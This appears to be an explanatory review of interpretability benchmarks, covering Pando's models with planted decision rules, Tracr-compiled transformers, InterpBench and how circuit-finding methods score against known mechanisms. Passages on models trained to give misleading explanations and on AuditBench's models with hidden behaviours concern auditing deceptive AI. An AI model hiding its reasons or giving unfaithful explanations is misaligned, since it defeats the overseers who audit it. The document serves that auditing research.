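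If a decision is a coin toss without the tool and certain with it, the information is ln 2, or about 0.69. The bound then allows a gain of 59 percentage points, while the true gain is 50. A five-point gain requires only 0.005, so even a tool that reveals very little could produce the gains in *Pando*.

The bound applies to ideal predictors, but a real agent may make poor use of its ten examples. A tool could then help by drawing attention to a pattern already visible in them. The researchers' "tree vote" baseline suggests that the agent leaves some information unused. This baseline samples 200,000 random trees, keeps those that fit the ten decisions, and predicts the decision on each new car by a vote among them. It uses nothing from inside the model, though it assumes that the rule is a tree. On models with misleading explanations, it was 78.5% accurate, compared with 75.0% for the agent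 without a tool and 78.7% for the agent with the best tool.

### What the tools added

Gradient attribution measures how quickly the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits changes with each input token's embedding. The researchers sum the results over each field's tokens to get one importance score per field. RelP (relevance patching) is a variant that modifies the gradient calculation. Circuit tracing produces a graph of features leading from the input tokens to the answer. To ask a model for its reasons, the researchers start its reply with its own decision and the word "because", then let it write ten more tokens.

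| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The elicitation confounder appears in the middle column. There, RelP beats the examples alone by 6.4 points, its largest lead in any column, but asking the model does better still. When models give no explanation or a misleading one, the two gradient methods still gain roughly 3 to 5 points over the examples alone, while asking the model helps little or makes results worse.

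The other tools bring no reliable benefit. The paper describes them as within about one point of the examples-only agent, but circuit tracing was 1.7 points worse than that agent on models without explanations and 2.3 points worse on models with faithful explanations.

RelP helps most when other evidence is scarce. With three examples instead of ten, its lead grows to about 10 points on models with no explanation or a misleading one. At depth 4, however, every agent that uses a language model scores only 57% to 61%, where guessing would give about 50%.

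All the methods in the *Pando* comparison work from the same ten inputs. In a blog post, one of the researchers contrasts this with *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, in which a black-box method could send the model many of its own prompts while the sparse autoencoder supplied results for a fixed set of 50. Fixing the inputs makes the comparison fairer but less realistic, since a real auditor would choose each question based on earlier answers.

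The researchers also gave a coding agent about 25 hours to build a better method from the same inputs. It tried 78 versions, including some that used sparse autoencoders and probes. The best version beat RelP by only one or two points, so clumsy prompting is probably not the main reason for the weak results.

### Naming the right fields

Accuracy depends on finding both the fields that matter and the thresholds. A tree of depth 4 uses only four fields but contains 15 questions, and ten examples can't determine all of their thresholds. The researchers therefore also use the F1 score to compare the fields in the agent's rule with the true ones.

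Wang and colleagues ran the RelP agent five times on one model whose true rule uses miles per gallon, interior and horsepower. The five runs produced different rules, with accuracies from 47% to 87%. The most accurate rule used price instead of horsepower, so its precision and recall on the fields were both two-thirds and its F1 was 0.67. Another run named only miles per gallon, which is a correct field, but its rule was only 57% accurate. So a description with a wrong field can predict decisions better than one that is correct but incomplete.

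On models without explanations, RelP raises average F1 by 16.8 points, from 61.6% to 78.4%, but accuracy by only 4.7 points. At depth 4, it raises F1 by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6, so the agent often learns which fields matter without being able to reconstruct the rule.

To see why the other tools do worse, the researchers converted each tool's output into importance scores for the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. They then calculated how much of the variance in these scores is explained by which field is being scored, and how much more is explained by whether that field belongs to the rule.

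| Tool | Which field it is | Whether it is in the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, gradient-ranked features | 0.5% | 0.1% |

RelP gives a car's condition an average score of 9.0 when condition is in the rule and 2.5 when it is not. For the sparse autoencoder that favours distinctive features, the researchers counted how often feature descriptions mention each field. Condition averages 123 mentions when it is in the rule and 110 when it is not, while colour averages zero in both cases. These features mostly detect that the text describes a car's condition, whether or not the model's decision depends on it.

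The paper's conclusion that gradients track "decision computation" is a little too strong, because gradient scores measure how the output responds to changes in the input. The researchers identify the true fields in nearly the same way, by changing one field at a time and checking whether the decision changes, so gradients have an advantage on this test. They can identify the inputs that matter without revealing any of the steps between those inputs and the answer.

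### A known rule and an unknown circuit

*Pando* explicitly does not claim that its models "encode their policies as explicit decision trees". However, its code repository refers to "planted decision-tree circuits", and its website attributes "an exact ground-truth circuit" to each model. The paper's disclaimer is the accurate description, because training rewarded only the right answers and, in some models, the right explanations.

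Fine-tuning changed only two kinds of matrix in the attention layers. These matrices help determine where each head attends and what it reads there. The researchers know which weights changed, but not which intermediate quantities the model now computes.

Even the simple rule about used and new cars allows more than one procedure. A model could check the car's condition, choose the matching limit and compare the price with it. It could also add $15,000 to the price of every new car and compare all prices with $60,000. Both procedures give the same answer for every car. If a tool reports that the model adjusts the price, the agent will therefore predict every decision correctly even if the report is false and the model actually chooses between two limits.

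Other trees fit as well as the planted one, because swapping the order of two questions can leave every answer unchanged and some questions make no difference. The *Pando* paper states that a tree of depth d always depends on exactly d fields, but Wang and colleagues found exceptions. In one tree of depth 3, the random answers at the ends of the branches made `condition` the only field that mattered, so the tree computes the same function as a tree with a single question. All nine methods they tested recovered that rule perfectly.

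*Pando* can therefore show whether a tool helps an agent predict decisions or name the relevant fields. It can also refute an account of a model's internals that implies the wrong decisions, such as a claim that the model ignores price when price affects its decisions. But if an account implies the right decisions, the benchmark can't show whether the model contains the circuit described.

### Whether a low-scoring tool could be right

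A tool can also score badly while describing the mechanism correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a model buys only used cars, and the logit lens ranks "yes" highest in layer 12 of 26 when the model reads about a used BMW. This may correctly show when the decision forms, but it does not help predict what the model will do with the next car.

The agent may also fail to use good information. The researchers had to filter the circuit traces and cut them to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's input. *AuditBench* found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which tools that did well on their own did not improve an agent's performance.

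*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 when the function's parameters were called "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min". An agent had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour, and none of three tools that read activations improved its predictions. The descriptions from one tool, which puts activations into words, usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Such a tool may describe the contents of activations correctly without showing the agent which features affect the behaviour.

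A low score may also partly reflect how the researchers trained the model, as with the planted beliefs about baking cakes. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the car models on the same rules, to the same 95% standard, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Differences in four measures of model quality accounted for 25% of the variance in the logit lens's improvement.

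The importance scores from the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders hardly change with the planted rule, so they can't be describing the part of the model that implements it. The agent is therefore probably not the main problem for these two methods. The scores may still describe other parts of the model correctly, such as how it recognises a brand. This evidence is limited because the scores depend on field names and published descriptions of features, so they would miss a feature that carries the decision under an unrelated label. The researchers also used autoencoders trained on the original model, partly because training new ones on the car data might have leaked extra examples of the rule.

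Circuit tracing's poor result is harder to interpret because the variance analysis did not include it. The traces may have missed the computation that fine-tuning added, or they may have contained it in a form that GPT-5.1 could not use. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a model whose circuit is known in advance.

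## Transformers compiled from a program

Researchers can get a network with a known circuit by writing an algorithm and converting it into weights. This requires a programming language whose instructions a transformer can all carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing).

### A language for transformers

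A RASP program works on whole sequences at once. It starts with `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2, ...) and builds new sequences of the same length from them.

Elementwise operations apply the same function to each position separately. For example, `tokens == "x"` turns the input x, a, c, x into 1, 0, 0, 1. In a transformer, an MLP performs these operations.

Two operations, select and aggregate, move information between positions. Select compares two sequences to mark which positions each position should read from. Aggregate then averages another sequence over those selected positions. Together they correspond to an attention head. Select sets the attention weights, which are equal for all selected positions and zero elsewhere, and aggregate computes the weighted average. To reverse a word, for instance, each position selects the one equally far from the other end,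 and aggregate copies the letter there.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues could therefore work out from a program how many layers and heads a transformer would need to run it. They trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks rather than generating the weights from the programs.

The best network for each task reached at least about 96% accuracy, but its attention clearly matched the program's in only one task, counting how often each token occurs in an input with a start marker. In the reversal task, only the second layer's attention matched. For sorting, networks with one layer instead of the program's two still averaged 99% accuracy. They seemed to count how often each token occurs and work out the sorted order from the counts. A RASP program for a task is therefore not a reliable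 guide to how a trained network does the task. To use the program as ground truth, researchers have to build it into the network's weights.

### From code to weights

Lindner and colleagues automated this step with Tracr. Their running example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
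```

The first line marks every x with a 1. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions.

Tracr first traces the program to build a dependency graph. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and, through the selection, on `indices`. Next, Tracr lists the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. With inputs of up to three tokens, for example, the fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

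Tracr then turns each operation separately into a piece of network. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP. If the operation maps categories to categories, the MLP is a lookup table with an entry for each possible value. If the operation maps numbers to numbers, the MLP is a piecewise approximation of the function. Each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head.

The fourth step arranges these blocks in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Tracr does this with rules of thumb, which sometimes make the network deeper than necessary. The fifth step gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, which are orthogonal to those of all other variables and reserved for it through every layer. A categorical variable gets one direction for each possible value, with a 1 on the direction for its actual value and 0 on the rest. A numerical variable gets a single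 direction, and its value is the position along that direction. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices of a standard transformer without layer normalisation.

### One input, step by step

The residual stream of the compiled network has 14 directions. Twelve hold the input, with one for each possible token, one for each position and one that is always 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. One MLP and one attention head do all the work. (Tracr's networks always begin with attention and end with an MLP, so this one also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing.)

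Suppose the input is a start marker followed by x, a, c, x. The embedding records each token and its position, so the a gets a 1 on the directions for "a" and for position 1. The MLP looks up each token and writes a 1 to `is_x` for the two x's and a 0 for the a and the c.

The attention head then scores every position that a given position could read from. The score is 1 for a selected position, ½ for the start marker, and 0 for any other. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, and the attention weights are proportional to e raised to the result. Each selected position therefore outweighs the start marker by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and the selected positions share practically all the weight equally. If no position is selected, the start marker receives practically all the weight, because the weights must add up to 1.

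| | x | a | c | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of positions selected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Weight on each | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the last x, for example, the head averages the four marks, ¼ + 0 + 0 + ¼, and writes ½ to `frac_prevs`. The output matrix reads the answer from there.

An attention head can only average, so counting requires an extra step. Tracr's program for sorting a list without duplicates counts how many other numbers are smaller than each number, because this count is the number's position in the sorted list, counting from 0. The head attends equally to the start marker and the w smaller numbers, and reads a 1 from the marker and a 0 from everything else. The average is 1/(1 + w), which an MLP converts to w. In the list 40, 7, 93, 12, two numbers are smaller than 40, so the head gets 1/3 and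 the MLP computes 3 − 1 = 2. A second attention head then moves 40 to position 2.

### What the compiler settles

Researchers know every variable in a compiled network, including which directions hold it, which layer writes it and which later blocks read it. They can also predict the result of an intervention. For example, if they change `is_x` at the token `a` from 0 to 1 just before the attention head, the program computes running averages of 1, 1, 0, 1, so the outputs should be 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. The network has to give the same outputs because the head reads these values only from the direction that holds `is_x`.

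The direction for the token "x" carries the same information as `is_x`, and a linear probe would succeed on either. But changing the token direction at that point would have no effect, because no later block reads it. The compiler's record therefore proves that a method is wrong if it identifies the token direction as the input to the last step.

The record does not show that the program is the only correct description of the weights. The vocabulary in this example is a, b, c and x, so a program that marks every token other than a, b and c would produce the same lookup table. Tracr also merges consecutive elementwise operations, so a program that doubles a number and then adds 1 should compile to the same weights as one that adds ½ and then doubles. Each program names an intermediate value that the network does not contain. The compiler also does not rule out a quite different algorithm that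 fits the same weights with its variables assigned to other parts.

### Squeezing the network into fewer dimensions

Reserving separate directions for every variable takes many dimensions. Researchers think that trained networks often need fewer because they use superposition, representing more features than there are dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to produce superposition in compiled networks by compressing them. They made every layer read from and write to a smaller residual stream through a single matrix, and trained only that matrix. Training penalised any difference from the original network, both in the final output and in the output of each layer.

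Compressing the running-fraction network from 14 dimensions to 6 caused almost no loss of performance. With 8 dimensions, the directions for `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the token "x" stayed mostly separate. The directions for the other tokens, which the task doesn't need, disappeared, and the directions for positions overlapped. The directions for `is_x` and the token "x" also partly overlapped, presumably because they carry nearly the same information.

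The sorting network also remained almost perfectly accurate after compression, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each number's place in the sorted list. The original network uses a separate direction for each possible place, while the compressed one seems to store the place as a number along a single direction.

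The compressed network may still follow the program in outline, by working out each number's place and moving the number there. The similarity score can't confirm this, because it doesn't test how later layers use the variable. Either way, the compiler's labels no longer describe the network exactly, even though training penalised changes at every layer. Scoring against those labels would penalise a method that correctly reported a single direction.

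### Scoring methods on compiled networks

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) tests ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits, on two compiled networks. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between components. It replaces what each connection carries with zero or with the value from another input, and permanently removes the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The correct circuit has 10 connections in the running-fraction network and 15 in a network that reverses lists.

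The researchers tried a range of thresholds and scored how well ACDC separated the circuit's connections from the others. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would get about 0.5. They filled the gaps between thresholds pessimistically, so a method can score below 0.5 without being worse than guessing. They also scored ACDC on two circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand in the language model GPT-2 Small. One completes a sentence with the right name, and the other completes a range of years with a later year.

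| Circuit | Values from another input | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiled, running fraction | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Compiled, reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 Small, choosing a name | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| GPT-2 Small, later year | 0.853 | 0.701 |

Replacing activations with zeros works perfectly on the compiled networks but is the worse choice on GPT-2, so a researcher who tuned ACDC on compiled networks would have chosen the wrong setting for a real language model. The contrast is weaker when ACDC measures changes in GPT-2's output with a task-specific metric. Zeros then lower the score for names from 0.589 to 0.447 but raise the score for years from 0.461 to 0.491. Some of ACDC's apparent errors on GPT-2 may also be mistakes in the circuits found by hand.

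The choice of replacement also affects which method looks best. A rival that ranks components by gradients scored 0.577 on list reversal under both settings, well above ACDC with values from another input and well below ACDC with zeros. (The paper's main text ranks ACDC first on this task even with values from another input, but its own table contradicts this.)

Replacing values with those from another input works badly partly because part of a compiled circuit handles only positions. In the running-fraction network, the attention pattern depends only on `indices`, which are the same for every input of a given length. The swap therefore replaces a value with an identical one, and ACDC discards a connection that the circuit needs. Conmy and colleagues randomised the positions in the replacement inputs to prevent this, but the scores in the table were still low. Replacing values with zeros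 probably works well because unused components in a compiled network already output zero, so zeroing them changes nothing. In a trained network, components that are irrelevant to a task usually still output something, and later layers may have adapted to it.

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score for a different method on four compiled networks, with inputs of up to six tokens. If several methods score 1, the test can't rank them. The paper also notes that a compiled network performs only one task, so its circuit is active on every input. In a language model, by contrast, much of the difficulty is separating one task's circuit from everything else the model does.

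Two or four networks are also too few for a benchmark. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 RASP programs and their compiled networks, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. Most programs use around six RASP functions, though a few are much longer. The researchers checked each program and its compiled network on the same 1,000 inputs, comparing the program with an equivalent Python function. These checks establish only that the function is right, while the mechanism is known from the compiler.

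The hope for TracrBench was that language models would write most of its RASP programs. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo wrote only 57 of 101 test programs correctly, with up to five attempts at each, although it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. The remaining programs were written by hand.

### Too tidy to be realistic

Gupta and colleagues argue that compiled networks are too unlike trained ones to be good test subjects. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, its features are never in superposition, and the task uses only a small part of the network. When they plotted the weights of one MLP matrix for the running-fraction task, the compiled network's distribution looked nothing like that of a network trained on the same task. Compression doesn't fully solve this problem, because it leaves all-zero components in place.

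Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects circuit discovery. For 11 randomly chosen tasks, they ran ACDC on compiled networks, ordinarily trained networks, and the networks in their own benchmark, which they had trained to follow the compiled circuits. They then ablated the components ACDC rejected at each threshold and measured the remaining accuracy. The results for the benchmark networks tracked those for the ordinarily trained networks more closely than the results for the compiled networks did.

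A method could exploit this tidiness by simply listing every component with a non-zero output. It would find almost exactly the right circuit in a compiled network, but would list nearly everything in a trained one. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with Tracr, which aligns each variable with individual coordinates of the residual stream, so anyone can read the variables directly from the activations. Rotating the whole space would hide the variables without changing what the network computes, but it would not add superposition or make the attention patterns less clear-cut.

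Thurnherr and Scheurer conclude that compiled networks are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. They argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure on compiled networks is informative even if success is not. Lindner and colleagues likewise call such tests "a minimum bar", but add that some methods might rely on features that only real networks have. ACDC with values from another input seems to be such a case, since it does badly on compiled circuits and fairly well on GPT-2. Because a failure may reflect something peculiar to compiled networks, researchers need to find out why a method failed before they reject it.

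*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats the concern that results on synthetic networks may not transfer to trained ones. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) uses the programs from *TracrBench* only as a starting point. It trains more realistic networks to follow 30 of the compiled circuits and keeps the 8 that pass its check.

### From weights back to a program

Huang and colleagues, who recovered the short sorting program described earlier, do the reverse of Tracr by translating an ordinarily trained transformer into a program. Their initial translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation. It gives each route through the network its own variable, expressed in tokens and positions instead of the network's internal coordinates.

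The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. For networks that find the most frequent character in a string, the translation has 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 lines with four. The researchers then use ablations to remove every part that hardly affects the output, and replace the remaining matrices with simple standard operations where they can. This reduced both programs to equivalent three-line versions. The network attends equally to every position in the string, which gives each character's share of the string, and outputs these shares as the logits.

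Program recovery works mainly for networks that also handle inputs longer than those in training. On algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues recovered programs for all eight tasks whose networks could do this and for none of the other three. On formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, they succeeded for 9 of the 14 languages whose networks handled longer inputs and for none of the other three. They take the failures as a sign that networks that can't handle longer inputs contain no short program. But a failed recovery is only weak evidence about the mechanism, because the method also failed on five networks that could handle longer inputs and, as the researchers acknowledge, may miss a program when one of its assumptions does not hold.

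The 90% match that Huang and colleagues require of a successful translation tests whether the program computes the same function as the network, not whether it follows the same steps. Better evidence that the steps match is that they began with a nearly exact translation and used ablations to decide what to remove. Even so, two networks trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats gave different programs, one using a table of three-token combinations and the other using only select and aggregate. Changing the random starting weights or the pruning strength can also change the program, though the versions are often similar.

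Other researchers have tried to recover programs from networks made by Tracr, where they can compare the result with the source code. An ordinarily trained network has no source code, so a program recovered from it is a hypothesis about the mechanism and can't be the ground truth for another method.

### Weights written by AI agents

By late 2026, AI agents could write a transformer's weights without a compiler. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, gave an agent a small transformer with empty weights and 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplication, sorting and edit distance. The agent had to set every weight in code, without training, and could revise its work over 30 to 50 rounds. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, each of the 26 runs, two per task, produced a network that got all 2,000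 new test examples right. The agent usually had an accurate network within the first tenth of its rounds and spent the rest making it smaller. The smallest accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters.

The network for the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how readable these weights can be. It repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), which has the same greatest common divisor. From 12 and 18, it goes through (6, 12), (6, 6) and (0, 6) to (6, 0), and the answer is 6. Three MLP units are enough for each step, because

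|A − B| = max(A − B, 0) + max(B − A, 0) and min(A, B) = B − max(B − A, 0).

The network repeats this step 1,000 times. This is exactly enough for numbers up to 999, because the slowest pairs, such as 999 and 1, take 1,000 steps to reach (1, 0). The procedure would fail on 5,000 and 1, which 1,000 steps reduce only to 4,000 and 1. Mehta and colleagues warn that perfect test scores do not guarantee correct answers on other inputs, and note that their test for this task uses only three-digit numbers. Someone who knows the mechanism can work out where the failures begin.

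These networks could make testbeds much easier to build, but their ground truth is less certain than Tracr's. Tracr derives the location of every variable from the program by fixed rules, whereas here the account of the mechanism comes from the agent's code and explanations. Mehta and colleagues tested these accounts by having the agent describe each network in at most 200 words and asking a fresh session to rebuild it from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were perfectly accurate, but this proves little about the mechanism because a different algorithm would also have passed. The networks' sizes are more informative, since the rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while networks that the agent built without a description had 2,043 times as many. Researchers would still have to check the description with interventions before using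 such a network as mechanism-level ground truth.

Writing weights directly doesn't resolve the realism objection either, since a network of 166 parameters is even less like a language model than most compiled networks are. The approach also requires a person or agent who knows an algorithm for the task. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive used 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses praise after a word such as "not". Mehta and colleagues call the rules for language tasks crude. On paraphrase recognition, one of the four language tasks, the networks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

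## Trained networks made to follow a known circuit

Compiled networks have a known mechanism but unrealistic weights. Interchange intervention training adds activation swaps to ordinary training, which on its own gives realistic weights but leaves the mechanism unknown, in an attempt to produce networks with both realistic weights and a known mechanism.

### Training on swaps

Let A be the algorithm and N the network. Write swap(N, b, s, L) for the network's output on base input b when the activations at location L come from source input s, and swap(A, b, s, v) for the algorithm's output when variable v takes its value from s. If the researchers assign v to L, training minimises

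Loss(swap(A, b, s, v), swap(N, b, s, L))

over many pairs of inputs. Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero for every pair, the mapping between v and L holds under intervention. The mapping can also hold when the loss is above zero, as it does in their small network for logical AND.

That network outputs "true" when its two hidden units add up to more than 1. Each unit should hold one of the two inputs, but each also receives the other input with a weight of 0.05. Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and the swap copies the first unit from the source into the base. The algorithm combines a "true" from the source with a "true" from the base, so it outputs "true". The network's units hold 0.45 and 0.5 after the swap, which add up to 0.95, so the network outputs "false".

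One training update fixes this by raising the main weights slightly and lowering the threshold, but it leaves both leaking weights at 0.05. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% therefore means that the leak no longer changes any answer, not that each unit holds only its own variable.

Geiger and colleagues wanted to give networks useful knowledge about a task, not to build testbeds. In one task, this knowledge was that one handwritten digit in a grid of four determines which of the others to read. On all three of their tasks, the method beat both extra training data and extra training objectives derived from the same algorithm.

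### Keeping the rest of the network out

The loss above is not enough for a testbed, because it includes no interventions on components without an assigned variable. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-unit network that should compute 3x + 2, in which only one unit has an assigned variable.

A trained network could give the right answers, and still give them when the assigned unit is swapped, even though its spare units also depend on the input. Suppose the assigned unit holds 3x, the two spare units hold x and 2 − x, and the output is the sum of all three. The output is then 3x + 2, which is right for every x. If x is 1 in the base and 4 in the source, swapping the assigned unit gives 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, which is also right because it equals 3 × 4 + 2. But copying just the spare unit that holds x changes the base answer from 5 to 8.

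Strict interchange intervention training, Gupta and colleagues' version, adds a term that catches this. It swaps the activations of a spare component u and penalises any departure from y, the correct answer for the base input:

Loss(y, swap(N, b, s, u)).

A third term, Loss(y, N(b)), is ordinary training with no swap.

The strictness term doesn't force spare components to output zero. They can add the same amount to the output on every input, because a swap then replaces a value with an identical one. This matters a lot for how people test circuits.

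Swapping one spare component at a time can also miss that component's effect, because another spare component could compensate for it. For most of their networks, Gupta and colleagues therefore swap a random set of spare components at once, including each with 50% probability.

### The 86 networks of InterpBench

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small networks. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a RASP program compiled with Tracr, and the compiled network supplies the target outputs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The trained networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two. Gupta and colleagues map each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the trained network, so the remaining heads have no counterpart in the compiled network.

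The last network follows a simplified version of the name-choosing circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 Small. In a sentence where John and Mary go to a shop and John gives something to someone, one component detects that "John" occurs twice, another passes this on, and a third raises the logits of every name except John.

Gupta and colleagues closely checked this network and 16 of the others. They had trained the 16 until both IIA and its strict counterpart, the share of spare-component swaps that leave the output unchanged, reached 100% on held-out inputs. They measured how often swapping each component changed the output. In 11 of the 16 networks, swapping any component of the planted circuit changed the output almost every time. No spare component changed the output in more than 9% of swaps, and most never did. Without the strictness term, some spare components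 had much larger effects.

One label looks wrong, because at least one component of the supposed circuit had no effect in a network that copies its input. Circuit components are still much more clearly separated from the rest than in GPT-2 Small, where swapping components in the hand-found circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for the rest. Swapping the first MLP, which the original study did not examine, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

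Replacing single components with their average activations gave similar results to swapping, but replacing them with zero did not. In a network that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, half of the spare components each changed at least 75% of the outputs when zeroed. In a spam detector, zeroing components of the planted circuit changed none of the outputs, while zeroing one of the spare components changed 10% of them.

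Constant contributions probably explain many of the effects of spare components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that replacing a component's output with its average or with its value on another input removes only the information that varies between inputs. Replacing it with zero also removes the constant part, which later layers may rely on. Gupta and colleagues concede that the zero-ablation results may mean their circuits "are not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider the method unreliable.

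A harder test replaces all the spare components at once, leaving only the planted circuit. When these components were replaced with averages, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. The network for computing the running fraction of x's, Tracr's own example, produced no output within 0.05 of the correct value. Its outputs were within 0.25 of the correct value 84% of the time, but that is a wide margin when correct values range only from 0 to 1.

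Gupta and colleagues reply that replacing many components together disturbs any realistic network. That may be true, but these 16 networks were trained with only one component outside the planted circuit replaced at a time, so training didn't ensure that they would still work with all of those components replaced. The planted circuit is the part that responds to the input, but in some of these networks it can't do the task alone.

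The other 69 networks were trained with the improved method, and nearly all of them score above 99.9% on accuracy, IIA and the strict measure. Gupta and colleagues did not run the same ablations on them.

### How realistic the weights are

For the running-fraction task, Gupta and colleagues also compared the networks' weight distributions using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence between the ordinarily trained network and the compiled one was 6.87. It was 0.16 between the ordinarily trained network and the one trained with strict swaps, and 0.12 when the strictness term was dropped, so by this measure the term makes the weights only slightly less realistic.

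A histogram of weights is weak evidence, though, because it doesn't show how they are arranged. The earlier comparison, which ablated the components that ACDC had rejected, is more informative. In that comparison, the accuracy of strictly trained networks correlated at 0.80 with that of ordinary ones, averaged over five tasks. For compiled networks the correlation was 0.57.

The training seems to introduce at least one artifact. The gradients in these networks are very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they reached 100% on both swap measures.

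### How the search methods scored

Small gradients are a problem for any method that relies on gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses them to estimate the effect of every connection at once. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points to get a smoother estimate. Subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which components or connections to keep. ACDC uses no gradients and tries the ablations one by one.

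Gupta and colleagues scored each method on the 16 networks by how well it separated the circuit's connections from the rest, then compared the scores with ACDC's. The middle column below gives the chance that a randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn score from the other method, so 50% means no difference.

| Rival method | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
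| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.03 |

ACDC clearly beats plain EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison on a handful of circuits had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, so the larger set of known circuits revealed a difference that the smaller one had not. The paper calls ACDC "substantially better" than the connection version too, but the 54% result is below the paper's own cut-off for even a small effect. The top three methods look roughly tied, though a test on 16 tiny networks can't rule out modest differences.

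Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on such simple networks will also fail on large language models. EAP's poor result is a reason to doubt this. If the small gradients caused it, they are a by-product of the training, and EAP might do better on a model without them.

The ground truth also goes no finer than whole attention heads. Training assigned variables to heads, but it did not fix whether a head does its job through where it attends or what it copies. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a head as found if a method finds any part of it.

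### When the worse circuit gets the better score

An ordinary network has no planted circuit to score a proposed circuit against, so researchers use faithfulness instead. Geng and colleagues asked whether faithfulness can be used to pick the better of two circuits of equal size.

Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench networks, all from the 69 that Gupta and colleagues checked less closely, and four tasks in pretrained language models, for which they started from published circuits found by hand. They had to adjust the planted circuits first. For task 93, which swaps neighbouring elements of a list, InterpBench's labels translate into 13 connections. Keeping only those connections can cut off signals that the planted components normally send elsewhere, so Geng and colleagues kept all 111 outgoing connections of those components. InterpBench evidently specifies the components better than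 the connections between them.

They then made rival circuits by replacing some of a circuit's connections, from just one up to 75% of them, with the same number from outside it. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 inputs by how close its output probabilities were to the full network's. They measured its behaviour on 100 other inputs, for nearly all tasks by how often it gave the same answer as the full network. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the worse behaviour has the higher faithfulness.

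The behaviour test always fills in the rest of the network with values from other inputs. The faithfulness test can also use averages or zeros. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for some of the tasks, counting only pairs that include the original circuit.

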